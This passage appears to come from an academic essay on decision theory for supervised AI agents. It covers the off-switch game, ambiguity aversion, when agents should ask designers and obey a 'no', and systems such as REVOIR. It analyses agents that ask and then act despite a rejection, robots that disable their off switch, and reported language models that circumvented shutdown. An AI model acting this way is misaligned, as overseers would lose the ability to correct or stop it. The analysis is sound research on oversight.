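The cut-off depends on the payoffs as well as the answer. If an unwanted plan lost 9 instead of 4, going ahead would still be the best policy beforehand, with a value of 0.5. But to continue after an objection, the agent would have to drop every reliability above 10/19, or about 53%. The more harm the plan could do, the less the agent can trust its designers' objection if it is to continue.

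Options that the agent never takes also affect which reliabilities it has to drop. Suppose that, with the original payoffs, it could instead run a harmless trial worth 1 whether or not the designers want the plan. Going ahead whatever the designers say is still the best policy. But to follow that policy after a no, the agent must value the plan at 1 or more. It therefore has to drop every reliability above 9/14 (about 64%), even though the designers' record and answer are the same as before.

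Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a rational person has no independent reason to distort her beliefs in this way. They also describe someone who can pay to increase her winnings if a ball is yellow. When she learns that the ball is not yellow, she bets on red if she paid and on black if she did not. By then she cannot recover the payment or win the extra money, so neither should affect her choice.

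Siniscalchi replies that the dependence on earlier choices is the purpose of the rules and involves no logical error. He shares some of the misgivings, however, and argues that a theory of ambiguity cannot fully achieve three things at once: allowing every attitude to ambiguity, making later choices depend only on what is still possible, and ensuring that agents follow their plans.

According to Siniscalchi, economists who apply these theories most often restrict the attitudes to ambiguity. Such a restriction can require the agent to give up something it knows. In the unclear-answer case, letting the reliabilities of a yes and a no vary separately made the agent willing to ask, but only by discarding its knowledge that the chances were exactly even.

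### Asking and then disregarding the answer

The table compares how these agents behave in the unclear-answer case.

| Agent | Attitude to asking | After a no | Reliabilities it still considers after a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated, with maxmin | refuses | would stop | 50% to 90% |
| Resolute, with maxmin | indifferent | goes ahead | 50% to 90% |
| Hanany and Klibanoff's | indifferent | goes ahead | 50% to 71% |
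| E-admissibility, no rule for ties | may ask or refuse | may stop or go ahead | 50% to 90% |

The resolute agent always carries out the plan, just as the sophisticated agent does. It is willing to ask when asking is free, but the answer is worth 0 to it, so even a slight drawback to asking would stop it. A designer who replaced the sophisticated agent with a resolute one would meet the critics' standard of rationality but would not prevent any unwanted actions.

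Asking might still help if it warned the designers of the agent's plan and they had another way to stop it. But designers who say no would normally assume they have stopped the plan. An agent that asks and then goes ahead could leave them worse informed than one that never asked, unless it tells them beforehand that a no will not change its decision.

An engineer trying to correct Hanany and Klibanoff's agent would also have trouble finding the error, because the agent's choice would fit its stated beliefs. The resolute agent could accurately report that the designers' "no" may be 90% reliable and that it is going ahead under its earlier plan. Hanany and Klibanoff's agent would report that the "no" is at most 71% reliable, a figure it derived from its own plan and not from evidence about the designers. If it used that range in its next decision about a similar plan, it would go ahead after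 a "no" there too.

Whether designers should want the agent to stop after a no depends on how reliable their answers are. If they know they are right 90% of the time, they would like it to stop, because that raises the plan's value from 3 to 4.3. If their answers are no better than chance, obeying them lowers the plan's value to 1.5. Reliable designers would do best with an agent that asked without foreseeing that it would stop after a no. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, as well as Siniscalchi, dismiss such naive agents as irrational, with some reason, since an agent that cannot predict its own choices may end up with an option that is worse than another it could have had, whatever happens.

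Keeping to a plan can mean obeying the designers. In the unclear-intent case with regret payoffs, the sophisticated agent gained nothing by asking because it would go ahead even if the designers said no. A resolute agent that does not randomise would ask and obey a no, which improves its worst value from −3.2 to −1.76.

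## Deferring to a human who may be mistaken

An agent that only asks a question still decides what to do with the answer. It can give up more control by proposing a plan and letting a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot would choose to do this.

In their game the robot moves first. It can carry out its plan at once, disabling its off switch if necessary. It can also switch itself off, or it can defer, which means announcing the plan and waiting for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off. The plan is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure of U.

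Let G be the plan's expected gain, counting every bad outcome as 0, and L its expected loss, counting every good outcome as 0. Acting at once is worth G − L. If the human approves the plan exactly when U is at least 0, deferring is worth G, because she stops the plan whenever it would do harm. Deferring therefore beats the better of acting and doing nothing by the smaller of G and L. This advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to the result that free information never has negative expected value.

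Neth illustrates the theorem with an example from Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a traveller. Rob thinks the booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob defers, there is a 60% chance that she approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so deferring is worth 18 on average.

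Rob should defer even if it is confident. Suppose the values run from −10 to 90, so that Rob is 90% sure she wants the hotel. Booking at once is then worth 40, and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The advantage of deferring has shrunk from 8 to 0.5 because there is much less harm for her to prevent.

The theorem depends on the human's choice being evidence about U. A robot that believes its off switch is pressed at random has no reason to leave it working. For example, if the traveller approved 60% of bookings at random, deferring about the first hotel would be worth only 6, and Rob would do better to book.

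### Approval that is always right

Neth gives two reasons why such a robot might not defer. First, it may not value learning, because it is averse to ambiguity, gives extra weight to bad outcomes or doubts its own updating. Second, the human's signal may mislead the robot about what she wants.

The first reason has no force while approval is always right. Compare the robot's three moves for each possible value of U:

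| Value of the plan | Act at once | Do nothing | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| U is positive | U | 0 | U |
| U is negative | U | 0 | 0 |

Deferring does as well as the best other move in both rows. Its expected utility is therefore at least as high as any other move's under every prior. Its lowest expected utility over any set of priors is also at least as high, so a maxmin agent loses nothing by deferring. The same holds for the smooth ambiguity model, and for any other rule that never ranks an option below one that does no better in any state.

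It makes no difference whether the human's decision takes effect automatically or the robot chooses again after hearing it. An approval leaves only good values of U possible, so the robot goes ahead whatever its priors were, and a rejection leaves only bad values, so it stops. In the unclear-answer case, the agent expected to react to a no in a way it disapproved of beforehand. That conflict doesn't arise when the human's approval is perfectly reliable. Doubts about updating could still matter if the robot chooses again, but not if it has handed over the decision, because then it doesn't need to update.

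The comparison assumes that the human can choose among everything the robot could do. Suppose Rob could also book a second hotel that it knows is worth 20 to the traveller. Deferring about the first hotel alone is worth 18, because she gets nothing if she rejects it. Rob would therefore book the second hotel without asking. If she can choose either hotel or no booking, she takes the first hotel when it is worth more than 20, which happens 40% of the time, and deferring is worth 28.

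She must also know what the plan is actually worth, not just its average worth given what she has heard. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that Garber and colleagues extended the off-switch game to players with private information and found that even an aligned robot may then resist shutdown. For example, the traveller might reject a hotel because she thinks it is far from the station, when Rob has checked that it is next door. Rob then sees her rejection as a mistake about U, although her judgement is sensible given what she knows.

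### Approval that may be wrong

Suppose the traveller gives the wrong verdict with probability e, whether or not she would like the hotel. She might misread the message, Rob might mishear her, or she might be deceiving herself about what she wants. When values run from −10 to 90, deferring is worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 − 0.1 × e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e

Since booking at once is worth 40, deferring is better only if e is below 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. Neth gives this limit for an expected-utility maximiser, so the problem does not depend on ambiguity aversion. In general, a robot that would otherwise act should defer only if e is below L/(G + L). For the first hotel, this limit is 8/26, or about 31%. For the plan in the unclear-answer case, it is 2/7, which matches the requirement that the designers be right at least 5/7 of the time.

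One could object that an error rate above 1% is pessimistic. Neth replies that a more confident robot would refuse to defer at a lower error rate. If the hotel's value ran from −1 to 99, the robot would refuse once the human's error rate exceeded about one in 10,000.

Ambiguity aversion makes the condition harder to meet. An expected-utility maximiser defers if its average estimate of e is below the limit. Suppose it thinks there is a 25% chance that the traveller errs 2% of the time and a 75% chance that she never errs. Its average estimate is 0.5%, so it values deferring at 40.3 and defers. A maxmin agent that cannot rule out an error rate of 2% values deferring at 39.7 and books the hotel. Both agents may have seen the same record of her past answers, and the maxmin agent would need a long record to rule out a rate as low as 2%.

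A maximiser that is sure the rate is 2% would also rather book than defer, but it would be willing to hear the traveller's verdict first. After a rejection, the chance that she really dislikes the hotel is about 84%. Rob would still book, because the 16% chance of a gain averaging 45 outweighs the larger chance of a loss averaging 5. Neth points out that deferring differs from learning because the robot gives up the option of overriding her. Learning is worth 40 to this maximiser, and deferring is worth a little less. The maxmin agent that allows for any rate from 0 to 2% would obey a rejection, since in its worst case the rejection is certainly right, and because it foresees this, it would rather not hear her verdict.

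Commitment made asking harmless in the unclear-answer case, but it doesn't make deferring attractive. Letting the designers decide has a worst value of 1.5, compared with 3 for going ahead regardless, so even a resolute agent would refuse to give them control. It would refuse because it allows for the possibility that the designers are no better than chance, not because of a conflict with its later choices.

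Deferring can also look bad to an agent that would otherwise do nothing, because in the off-switch game the robot must go ahead once the human approves. In the unclear-intent case, suppose the designers' reliability is also unknown, somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9. Asking is worth 0, since the agent can still decline after a yes. Deferring is worth −0.6 in the worst case, because an approval no better than a coin toss could commit the agent to a plan with only a 20% chance of being wanted. Designers can avoid this by letting the agent decline an approved plan while requiring it to obey a rejection.

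Binding the agent can also help it. With the regret payoffs in the unclear-intent case, an off switch that the sophisticated agent can't override gives it the commitment it needs to benefit from the designers' answer.

### Which mistakes matter

A single error rate hides a difference between two kinds of mistake. Let the traveller reject a hotel she would like with probability r, and approve one she would dislike with probability s. For the second hotel, deferring is then worth

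40.5 × (1 − r) − 0.5s

Even if she approved everything (s = 1), deferring would be worth 40, the same as booking at once. Mistaken approvals can make her supervision useless, but only mistaken rejections can make it worse than having none. If s is 0, Rob needs r to be below 1.2%, so the limit on her errors is almost entirely a limit on mistaken rejections.

If the human never rejects a good plan, deferring is at least as good as acting whatever U is, and therefore also under maxmin. To persuade an ambiguity-averse robot that is ready to act to defer instead, designers would therefore do best to supply evidence that they seldom reject good plans. Evidence that they catch most bad plans is no substitute, and neither is a single overall accuracy figure, which could hide how often they reject good ones. For a robot inclined to do nothing, only mistaken approvals can make deferring worse than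 switching off.

It also matters how large the mistakes are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mainly when little is at stake. She lets the plan go ahead with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/b))

where a larger b means more mistakes. Suppose b is 6.6 for the traveller. She would wrongly reject a hotel worth 10 to her about 18% of the time, but one worth 45 only about once in 900 times. For the second hotel she would give the wrong verdict in about 8% of cases overall, and deferring would still be slightly better than booking. When her errors are equally likely at every value, the limit is 1.2%.

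This model is more favourable to deference, but an ambiguity-averse robot may doubt its assumption about human error. People sometimes make serious mistakes about serious matters, and a robot with little evidence about how the traveller decides would have to include priors in which she makes them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also accept that some people should not have an off switch. Their example is a toddler being taken to preschool by a self-driving car, which knows roughly what it should do, while the toddler can't judge whether the car is driving correctly.

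For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, they derive the gain from deferring:

v × E[π′] − |m| × Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to let the plan proceed as its value rises, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her interventions depend on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if her interventions were random. If the robot is certain of U, the first term is zero, so it will defer only to a human who never errs.

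The game also treats the human as the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source might disable its switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

### Doubt about the plan itself

Ambiguity aversion favours deference when the robot is unsure about the plan, because it lowers the worst case of acting. Suppose Rob no longer knows that the traveller has a 90% chance of liking the second hotel. It still expects an average gain of 45 if she likes it and an average loss of 5 if she doesn't. If p is the chance that she likes it, booking is worth 50p − 5. Deferring is worth

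45p(1 − e) − 5(1 − p)e

Both values fall as p falls, but the value of booking falls faster, because deferring lets her stop most of the bookings she would dislike. The table shows what a maxmin agent would choose if it allowed for an error rate of up to 2%.

| Lowest credible p | Worst value of booking | Worst value of deferring | Error rate at which they are equal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
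| 0.9 | 40 | 39.7 | 1.2% | book |
| 0.8 | 35 | 35.3 | 2.7% | defer |
| 0.7 | 30 | 30.8 | 4.5% | defer |
| 0.5 | 20 | 22.0 | 10% | defer |

The robot switches from booking to deferring when the lowest credible p drops below about 0.84. Whether ambiguity aversion makes a robot harder to supervise therefore depends on what the robot is unsure about. Doubt about the traveller's judgment makes deferring less attractive, while doubt about the hotel makes it more attractive, at least while the robot would otherwise book. Once the lowest credible p is below 0.1, further pessimism makes deferring less attractive again, just as it made asking less attractive in the unclear-intent case.

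A set of priors may also help with a problem that Neth considers more serious than the error rate. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying the right reward function. But if signals can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its prior over human preferences, which may be just as hard to specify. Suppose Rob's prior for the hotel's value runs from −10 to 90, but the true range is −90 to 10. Rob thinks the traveller errs 2% of the time, so it books without asking, and she loses 40 on average. If it had deferred, she would have lost only 0.32 on average. Neth describes a case with higher stakes, also from Russell, in which a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot were confident enough, it would carry out the plan without asking.

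A maxmin agent that considered both ranges would not book without asking, but it would not defer either, because under the pessimistic range deferring loses 0.32 and doing nothing loses nothing. Designers who widen a robot's set of priors to stop it from acting alone may get a robot that rarely proposes anything.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar trade-off without ambiguity. When they made a robot more uncertain than its evidence warranted, it had a stronger incentive to wait for the human, but it produced less value for her. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and that an underconfident one will be ineffective.

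### Humans whose comparisons are noisy

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives the five statistics on which a robot's choice depends, whatever its beliefs and whatever the pattern of human irrationality. Benavoli and colleagues consider that analysis artificial because it represents an irrational human as someone who minimises her own utility. In their model, she wants what is best for her but can't always tell two options apart.

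The robot first learns about her from a record of earlier choices, then finds a new option that may be better than what she has now. If it defers, she compares the new option with the old one, and a random error affects her estimate of each. Benavoli and colleagues derive when the robot should let her decide:

| | Robot certain of her utility | Robot uncertain of her utility |
|---|---|---|
| She always picks the better option | deferring ties with the best other move | deferring is always optimal |
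| Her comparisons are noisy | deferring is never optimal | deferring is optimal if the uncertainty outweighs the noise |

The top row follows because deferring gives her the larger of the two values. In the lower left cell, the robot already knows which option is better, and deferring gives a chance mixture of the two, so the robot cannot gain by deferring.

The lower right cell is the realistic one, and the earlier formula for the gain from deferring still applies there. Suppose the robot expects the new option to be better by 40, with a standard deviation of 30, so acting alone is worth 40. If the error in each of her estimates has a standard deviation of 10, deferring is worth 40.7 and the robot defers. If the errors are twice as large, deferring is worth 38.8 and it acts alone. With the same large errors but an expected improvement of only 10, deferring is worth 14.4, and the robot defers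 again. Uncertainty is therefore necessary but not sufficient for deference to a fallible human.

Benavoli and colleagues checked this in 1,000 simulations, each with a random utility function and 30 noisy choices. A robot that made a single best estimate of the utility, as a standard neural network does, never deferred. Robots that used any of three approximations to Bayesian updating did defer, and mostly made similar decisions. A rough measure of uncertainty was enough to produce deference in these simulations, which partly answers the worry that exact updating is intractable. It may not be enough in every case.

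Penalising messages weakens the robot's incentive to defer. If each message carries a penalty, a robot that is certain of the human's utility never defers, even to someone who never errs. Benavoli and colleagues therefore advise people who value their supervisory role not to penalise a robot for contacting them. In the second hotel, perfect approval gains Rob only 0.5, so a message with a larger penalty would not be worth sending.

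### Options the human cannot compare

A human can look unreliable without making any mistake. Suppose the expensive hotel scores 30 higher than the alternative on comfort but 20 lower on the traveller's budget. If she has no settled trade-off between the two, she may approve the hotel one day and reject it the next. Benavoli and colleagues show that a robot which assumes she has a single utility function will treat this as noise, and that the apparent noise is greatest where her aims conflict. A robot that is confident in its estimate of her average trade-off will then override her. They note that preference data for training language models have the same fault, because people usually have to choose one of two answers.

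Benavoli and colleagues' remedy is to let people report that two options are incomparable. The robot then learns a separate utility for each of the human's aims, and it keeps her current option unless she judges the new one better. If she makes no errors, deferring to her is undominated, meaning that no other move is better on all her aims, whether or not the robot is certain of them. If her judgments are noisy, deferring is always dominated when the robot is certain of her aims, and depends on the case when it is uncertain. Where deferring is undominated, the robot may defer but doesn't have to, much as Bradley and Steele's preferred rule permits an agent to accept free information. Benavoli and colleagues expect robots to defer more often this way, because several utilities are harder to learn than one.

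They also reply to the suggestion that a robot needs sets of probabilities. In their view, critics confuse how the robot learns with what it learns. A robot can hold one precise probability distribution over the possible utilities of a human whose own preferences are incomplete, and it would then avoid the aversion to information that maxmin creates. But its designers would still have to choose the distribution, which was the reason for considering sets of priors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an earlier paper by the same three authors, assumes that the robot and the human both know the prior. It says that this is unlikely in practice and leaves open how the results depend on the prior.

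Their answer to the problem of misleading signals is also incomplete. Modelling human error from the start makes the robot's decision more accurate, but does not guarantee that it will defer. They argue that the human has no incentive to lie to a robot that serves her preferences. This rules out strategic deception between one person and one robot, but she could still deceive herself or make a slip.

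### Obeying a shutdown instruction

For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues propose a rule that does not depend on the value of the human's information. The robot first compares its options by whether they comply with her instruction to shut down or stay on, and considers the task only to break ties. A large fixed bonus for compliance would not be enough, because a robot with enough tasks to finish could gain more by ignoring her. Under a strict ranking, neither the value of the tasks nor doubts about her judgment can outweigh the instruction.

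The drawback is that the robot must stop even when the human is wrong. Benavoli and colleagues think this is acceptable for shutdown because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. They are less confident about broader commands such as "do not kill", which, taken literally, might forbid the robot to drive. How to build the ranking into a real system remains an open problem. They cite tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

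Strict priority for shutdown also leaves part of the original question unanswered, because it applies only once the human has given an instruction. If she has said nothing about a plan, the robot still has to decide whether to propose it to her or carry it out, which again depends on how much it trusts her judgment and how sure it is of the plan.

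## Rules for deciding when to ask

When a robot's designers have said nothing about a plan, it has to decide whether to ask them. Several recent agents built on language models use the calculation behind Good's theorem, but subtract a penalty for each question. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple version. The agent estimates how much the answer to each question would improve its choice, then subtracts the burden that answering puts on the user. It asks the question with the highest result, provided that result is above zero.

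A common alternative is for the agent to ask until it is confident enough, but this ignores the stakes. Dong and colleagues gave an agent 1 point for identifying an animal and 10 for diagnosing a patient. An equally uncertain agent should ask more questions about the patient, but with a single confidence threshold it would stop at the same level of confidence in both tasks. Dong and colleagues' own rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

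A designer may choose how valuable an answer must be to justify a question, rather than basing this on a measurement of anyone's effort. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) built robots that ask a person to choose between two actions when the expected value of her answer exceeds a threshold. They picked a threshold that made the robot ask roughly as many questions as they wanted.

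### How REVOIR decides

In September 2026, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues presented a more elaborate system called REVOIR in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. One of their test questions is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which could refer to any of several films.

REVOIR first has a language model generate five guesses about what the user means, such as the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. The model scores each guess from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and REVOIR divides each score by the total to get weights that add up to one. It then drafts an answer, has the model score the draft against each guess, and takes the weighted average of those scores. The value of answering now is this average, minus a penalty if the draft is long.

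To value each of five candidate questions, REVOIR simulates the user's reply under each guess. After each simulated reply, it revises the weights, drafts a new answer and scores it in the same way. If the best question is worth more than answering now, even after a deduction for the effort of reading and answering it, REVOIR asks it and starts again with the real reply.

Suppose REVOIR gives the 1947 film a weight of 0.6 and the remake 0.4, and an answer scores 1 for the right film and 0 for the wrong one. Answering at once has an expected score of 0.6. Asking which film the user means scores 1 minus a penalty for the question, so REVOIR asks if the penalty is below 0.4. Asking first matters most when nobody can undo a mistake. If the user can correct one with no more effort than answering a question, REVOIR should answer first, because she then has to make that effort only 40% of the time.

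Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions from the CondAmbigQA collection. A language model played the user and graded the final answers from 0 to 1. The table shows some results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, when the user could not correct the answer.

| Method | Questions asked | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.49 |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 3.8 | 0.54 |
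| REVOIR, short messages | 1.9 | 0.54 |
| REVOIR, long messages allowed | 5.6 | 0.55 |
| Ask whatever reduces uncertainty most, long messages allowed | 9.1 | 0.54 |
| Rephrase the right answer, given in advance | 0 | 0.62 |

REVOIR's answers are barely better than those of the other methods that ask, so its advantage here is that it asks fewer questions. One method scored higher (0.56) by generating twenty responses and choosing among them, but it processed more than three times as much text as REVOIR did even with long messages. When the user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR with short messages asked one question per conversation instead of two, while the other methods asked more than before.

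The second test, ADAPT, simulates cooking for a person with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences without examples of other users' preferences, and 56% to 59% with them. A model trained to ask useful questions satisfied 44%. An agent that always asked did about as well as REVOIR did without examples, but asked eleven times as many questions.

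When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini above its low setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models use the extra effort to compose a better answer, not to check whether they have understood the request. A designer therefore can't assume that an ordinary reasoning agent will consult people more often if it reasons for longer.

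The grading may have made asking look less useful than it is. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better when it asked no questions than with any of the methods that ask, apparently because it listed the actors from several versions of the film and the graders did not penalise the extra names. An assistant deciding whether to carry out a plan can't cover both options in this way.

### Scores that stand in for probabilities

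Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that they may have no trustworthy prior over what users want, and no trustworthy likelihood, which is the probability that a user with a given aim would say what this user said. A language model can assign a probability to any sentence, but they note that this probability often changes with typos or the length of the text. REVOIR instead uses scores out of ten, which become probabilities only when it divides them by their total.

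A small change in such scores can change what an agent does. Suppose a model gives 3 out of 10 to "the designers want the plan" and 7 to "they do not". Then the probability that they want it is 0.3, the plan is worth 0.2, and the agent acts. If the first score were 2, the probability would be 0.22, the plan would be worth −0.9, and the agent would not act. A cautious designer might treat every score within a point of the model's as credible, which would give the agent a set of priors. If the agent then applied maxmin, it could again refuse free answers.

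Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use essentially Good's argument to prove that a free answer never has negative expected value under REVOIR's rule. The proof assumes Bayesian updating and a fixed list of possible actions. On CondAmbigQA, however, REVOIR rescores its guesses after each reply, and the new weights need not average to the old ones. It also drafts new answers each time, so the list of actions is not fixed.

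A further theorem, which covers the new drafts, guarantees a gain from asking only if the expected improvement exceeds an allowance for bad drafts. Asking may still help when the improvement is smaller. For example, if each draft has a 70% chance of scoring within 0.05 of the best possible answer, the allowance is 0.335 with one draft and about 0.05 with five. REVOIR writes only one draft on CondAmbigQA.

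REVOIR also relies on its own model of how users reply. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this reliance by having the simulated user answer one question in five with a remark REVOIR did not expect, such as "Just go with your best guess". REVOIR still gave more correct answers than the other methods when the user could not correct them. But an agent can tell that such a remark contains no information, whereas in the unclear-answer case it receives a definite yes or no that may be worthless. The test did not include false answers.

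*CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on personalised assistants, gives a rule for when to ask if the answer may be false. If every mistake carries a penalty of 1, the agent should ask when its own chance of error exceeds the answer's chance of error plus the penalty for asking. An agent that is wrong 20% of the time should therefore ask for an answer that is wrong 10% of the time if the penalty for asking is less than 0.1. If the answer's error rate could be anything from 5% to 25%, the rule no longer determines whether this agent should ask, even when asking carries no penalty.

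Most of these rules also consider one question at a time. When the designers are as likely to want a plan as not, one or two answers from a source that is right 60% of the time are worth nothing to the agent. But three independent noes lower the probability that they want the plan to 0.23, and the agent then stops. Three answers together are therefore worth 0.11, yet an agent that values each question separately never asks the first. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) describes the same problem in agents that must give up some reward to observe their rewards. One more observation seldom changes which option looks best, so a short-sighted agent stops observing too soon. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list this short-sightedness among REVOIR's limitations.

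How much a question burdens the designers also depends on what else they are doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies several tasks that share one person's attention. An agent can search for the missing information itself, which leaves that person free to help with the other tasks, or it can ask and do independent work while it waits. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) adds that existing theories all imply that a question's value depends on when the agent asks it, but that none of that work had measured this in long tasks. A rule that assigns every question the same fixed burden leaves out both effects.

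### Choosing questions by regret

An older approach needs no prior. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012; first presented in 2009) assumes that the agent knows only an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each situation. A policy's regret under a given reward function is the difference between its value and that of the best policy for that function. The agent uses the minimax regret criterion, choosing the policy whose largest regret over all reward functions within the bounds is smallest.

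The agent then asks questions of the form "Is this reward at least b?", where b is halfway between the bounds, so either answer halves the gap. To choose which reward to ask about, it considers its current policy and the rival policy that would cause it the most regret. It multiplies the gap for each reward by how often either policy would collect that reward, and asks about the reward with the largest product.

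A maxmin agent can use the same method, but it considers only its own policy. That policy tends to avoid anything that might be bad, so the agent asks little about the opportunities it passes up. The regret-minimising agent asks about them because a missed opportunity is one source of regret.

Regan and Boutilier compared the two on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. The regret-minimising agent found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions on average, and could prove its policy optimal after fewer than 100. By then it had removed only about a third of the original uncertainty, measured by the total width of the gaps. An agent that always asked about the widest gap removed 84% but reduced its regret more slowly.

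In a second problem, the agent had to divide computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of situation and action. The regret-minimising agent's regret was almost zero after 200 questions, and it had asked about only 12% of the combinations. The maxmin agent's questions covered 68%. The regret-minimising agent's questions were more useful, so it even ended up with better worst-case values than the maxmin agent, which was trying to maximise them.

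These agents received correct answers. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to later work, so their results show that regret is a good guide to what to ask, but they don't show that it makes an agent willing to consult an unreliable source. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) allow for inconsistent answers by assuming a limit on the size of the errors. They developed the method partly to help a Los Angeles agency decide who should receive scarce housing. They found that the best questions change when the agent minimises its largest regret instead of maximising its worst-case value.

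*High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) lets users skip questions or stop early, and finds options with low regret without first choosing which attributes matter. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from average rather than maximum regret, so it again requires a prior. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) ignores regret and picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward most. REVOIR's results on CondAmbigQA suggest that an agent using this rule may keep asking after the answers have stopped improving its choice.

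*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out two limits of minimax regret. The agent can't tell in advance how many questions it will need to bring its regret below a given level. Low regret over one set of options also doesn't generally carry over to another, because the agent may have learned little about what people want beyond the choice at hand. An agent that is given new plans every week may therefore have to start over each time.

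### Four remedies for the unclear-answer case

None of these systems was designed for the unclear-answer case, in which the reliability q could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9. The maxmin agent then acts at once, because acting is worth 3 and asking could be worth as little as 1.5. A resolute agent avoids the loss only by ignoring a "no". Four other remedies change either the answers or the rule for asking.

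Designers can make their answers more reliable. The agent loses nothing by asking and obeying if the lowest credible q is at least 5/7, or about 71%. To convince it that q is this high, designers need a record of earlier answers. If 18 of 20 were right, a reliability of 5/7 fits the record about an eighth as well as a reliability of 90%. If 36 of 40 were right, it fits about a sixtieth as well. But an agent that updates every prior will still keep q = 0.5 in its set, so designers would also need a rule for discarding priors, such as a likelihood threshold.

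Wrongful rejections are the mistakes that matter most, and they are also the hardest to record. Designers who wrongly approve a plan find out when they see the result, but if they wrongly reject one, the agent stops and nobody sees that the plan would have been welcome. A record built from completed plans can therefore make designers look more reliable than they are. Some answers will also be unreliable because the designers haven't worked out what they want. London and Mohseni (2025) prove in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that, under fairly general conditions, a person who is unsure of her own values can expect to gain by pausing to refine them, so a slow answer may be better than a quick one.

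Another remedy is to value the query using a single prior but still choose the plan by maxmin. The agent then asks only if its expected q is at least 5/7. This threshold is no lower than before, because the agent foresees that it will still stop after a "no". If it has a uniform prior over reliabilities from 0.5 to 0.9, its expected q is 0.7, just below the threshold. The query is then worth −0.1, so the agent doesn't ask.

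The remedy works better when designers are probably reliable but might not be. With an expected q of 0.8, the agent values the query at 0.6, even if it can't rule out a q of 0.5. But the designer has to supply an expected reliability, and the reason for using a set of priors was that nobody could justify one.

Mixing the rules in this way can also make an agent too eager to ask. In the unclear-intent case, an agent that chooses its actions by maxmin does nothing unless it hears a yes. If it judges the query by a single prior of p = 0.5, it values an answer at 3.6, six times as much as an agent that uses that prior throughout.

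A third possibility is a fixed rule that the agent must ask before doing anything irreversible, however little it thinks the answer is worth. If it obeys the answer, it is at most half as likely to carry out an unwanted plan in the unclear-answer case. But the worst expected value falls from 3 to 1.5, so designers who adopt the rule accept the loss that the agent was trying to avoid.

When unwanted plans are rare, the rule leads to many questions and stops many wanted plans. Suppose one irreversible plan in 100 is unwanted and the designers are right 90% of the time. For each unwanted plan they stop, they will answer about 111 questions and stop 11 wanted plans. If a wanted plan is worth 10, obeying them is worthwhile only when an unwanted plan would do more than 110 of harm. That may well be true of deleting a company's records, but not of sending an ordinary email, which is just as irreversible.

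Designers must therefore list the acts that require a question, and somebody must decide whether a new act belongs on the list. If the agent decides, its reluctance to ask may lead it to classify too many acts as reversible. The rule must also require the agent to obey the answer, since an agent that asks only because it has to can still go ahead after being told no. Too many questions may make things worse if designers start approving plans without reading them. The results on ADAPT suggest that always asking can be wasteful even when the answers are good, although the agents in that comparison also differed in other ways.

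The last remedy is to minimise the largest regret over the possible reliabilities. For each reliability q, regret is how much less the agent's policy is worth than the best policy for that q. If the designers are right 90% of the time, the best policy is to ask and obey, which is worth 4.3. Acting at once is worth 3, so its largest regret is 1.3. Asking and always obeying does worse, because its regret is 1.5 if the answer is worthless.

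The agent can do better by asking, then randomizing if the answer is no. Let r be the probability that it acts despite a no. Its regret is 1.3r if q is 0.9 and 1.5(1 − r) if q is 0.5. These are equal when r is about 0.54, which makes its largest regret about 0.70. The value of a free query, measured as the reduction in largest regret, is therefore about 0.60. The agent would choose the same r if it recalculated after hearing a no, so it would keep to its original plan.

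This only partly helps designers. The chance of an unwanted plan falls from 50% to between 29% and 38%, but when designers say no, the agent still acts more than half the time, choosing at random when to do so. If it could not randomize, asking would not reduce its largest regret. The agent becomes more obedient as the stakes rise. If an unwanted plan lost 9 instead of 4, the agent would act after a no only about 7% of the time.

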